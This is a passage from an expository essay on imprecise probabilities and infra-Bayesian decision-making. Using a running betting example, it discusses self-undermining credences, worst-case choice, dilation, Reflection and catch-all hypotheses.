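Sets of probabilities may also help where every definite belief undermines itself. In *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, Campbell-Moore starts from theories of truth in which some sentences can be neither definitely true nor definitely false. These theories can give a stable interpretation even to a language that contains the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". She applies the same approach to rational belief and, for some cases that philosophers had presented as challenges to rationality, finds indeterminate belief states that don't undermine themselves.

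For example, suppose $C$ is the claim that Emmy gives $C$ a probability below 50 per cent. If her probability is 0, $C$ is true and she should move to 1. If it is 1, $C$ is false and she should move to 0. Neither probability is stable, but the set $\{0, 1\}$ is, because correcting each member produces the other. If the set must be convex, it has to include every probability from 0 to 1.

This is consistent but not very informative. It also assumes that nothing settles which member of the set is her belief. If the set is a definite fact about her brain, a new claim can refer to it: "Not every probability in Emmy's set for this claim is above 50 per cent." If they are all above 50 per cent, the claim is false and they should all be 0. Otherwise, the claim is true and they should all be 1. Similarly, if a traffic service publishes a range, drivers will react to the range.

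### Caution and ignorance

Choosing the option with the best worst case can mean passing up good opportunities. Suppose Emmy's breaks have an average chance of 40 per cent and nobody who sells her tickets knows when she is tired. She then gives up an average of 10 pence each time she refuses a 30-pence ticket on a break. The rule can also prefer an option that always pays 30 pence to one that usually pays 90 pence and never less than 29.

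Defenders of infra-Bayesianism can reply that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses, each a credal set, and considers the worst case only within each set. Some of these sets are narrow, and if a narrow set keeps fitting the evidence, the agent learns to rely on it. This answers the objection when a suitable narrow hypothesis is available, but if all the true hypotheses are broad, the agent stays cautious.

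Some philosophers hold that a person with no evidence about a claim should represent her belief by the whole interval from 0 to 1. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that this prevents learning from experience in certain cases. Suppose Emmy's set includes every prior about a coin's bias, even those that barely change with evidence. After a hundred heads in a row, some members of the set still give the next head a probability near 0, so her range hasn't narrowed.

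Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids this problem. For example, Emmy could limit her set to priors that carry no more weight than two imaginary tosses. After 98 real tosses with 49 heads, her probabilities for heads on the next toss range only from 49 to 51 per cent. But she has to choose that limit before she knows how regular the coin is, and if its bias changes from day to day, the narrow range may be wrong.

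### When learning widens the range

New evidence can make an imprecise belief less precise, whatever the evidence turns out to be. This is called dilation. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and hides it, so Emmy gives heads exactly 50 per cent. An unrelated event has a chance $g$ that she knows only to lie between 0.2 and 0.6. A friend then tells her whether the two "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and the event happened, or it landed tails and the event didn't. By Bayes' law,

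$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{match})=g\qquad\qquad P(\text{heads}\mid\text{no match})=1-g$$

Her range for heads becomes 20 to 60 per cent if they match and 40 to 80 per cent if they don't. She knows beforehand that either answer will replace a precise belief with a vague one.

This seems to violate Reflection, the principle that a person's present belief should agree with what she expects to believe later. In this case, every member of the set satisfies Reflection, since its two later probabilities average to 50 per cent. Moss also denies that people with imprecise beliefs must violate the principle.

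Dilation still affects choices. Before her friend speaks, Emmy would pay 45 pence for a ticket that pays a pound on heads. If she then considers only her new range, she would refuse the ticket whichever answer her friend gives, and she might even pay her friend to keep quiet.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this. Suppose she had planned to buy the ticket after either answer, and then hears that the two match. If she also counts what the plan would have earned had they not matched, buying is worth 5 pence for every possible $g$, while refusing could be worth as little as −2.5 pence, so she buys. Her range for heads is still wide, but her choice no longer depends on that range alone.

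### One distribution with a catch-all

A Bayesian can answer that Emmy had trouble with the coin because she considered too few hypotheses. If she adds a catch-all hypothesis that gives every toss even chances, with a prior weight of 1 per cent, her total surprise can never exceed that of the fair-coin forecaster by more than 6.6 bits, and her posterior settles on the catch-all. Without it, she accumulated about 265 extra bits of surprise over 10,000 tosses.

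The Bayesian can add that choosing by the worst case means treating the world as an opponent, though most of it isn't one. When Emmy does face an opponent, such as the colleague who exploits her tiredness, she can treat his offers as evidence. A single distribution would then protect her without making her refuse everyone else's offers.

These are good reasons to use a single distribution when Emmy can describe roughly how her other hypotheses might fail. But a catch-all has to make definite predictions about everything she might bet on. If it covers only the tosses, a seller who has seen the coin can offer her 45-pence tickets on heads whenever it has landed tails, and she will keep buying them. A credal set can leave open how the offers depend on the tosses, but it must still contain the truth. Appel and Kosoy therefore claim only that their framework weakens the realizability assumption.

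Emmy could also use a set as her catch-all. If she gives 95 per cent of her confidence to the hypothesis that a break has a 40 per cent chance, and 5 per cent to an open hypothesis that allows any chance, her probability of a break ranges from 38 to 43 per cent. She would now buy the 30-pence ticket on a break, which she refused before. But when new evidence arrives, she has to decide how well the open hypothesis predicted it. If she always uses the highest probability it allows, ten tosses of a coin multiply its odds against the fair-coin hypothesis by 1,024, however they land. If she uses the lowest, which is zero, the first toss eliminates it.
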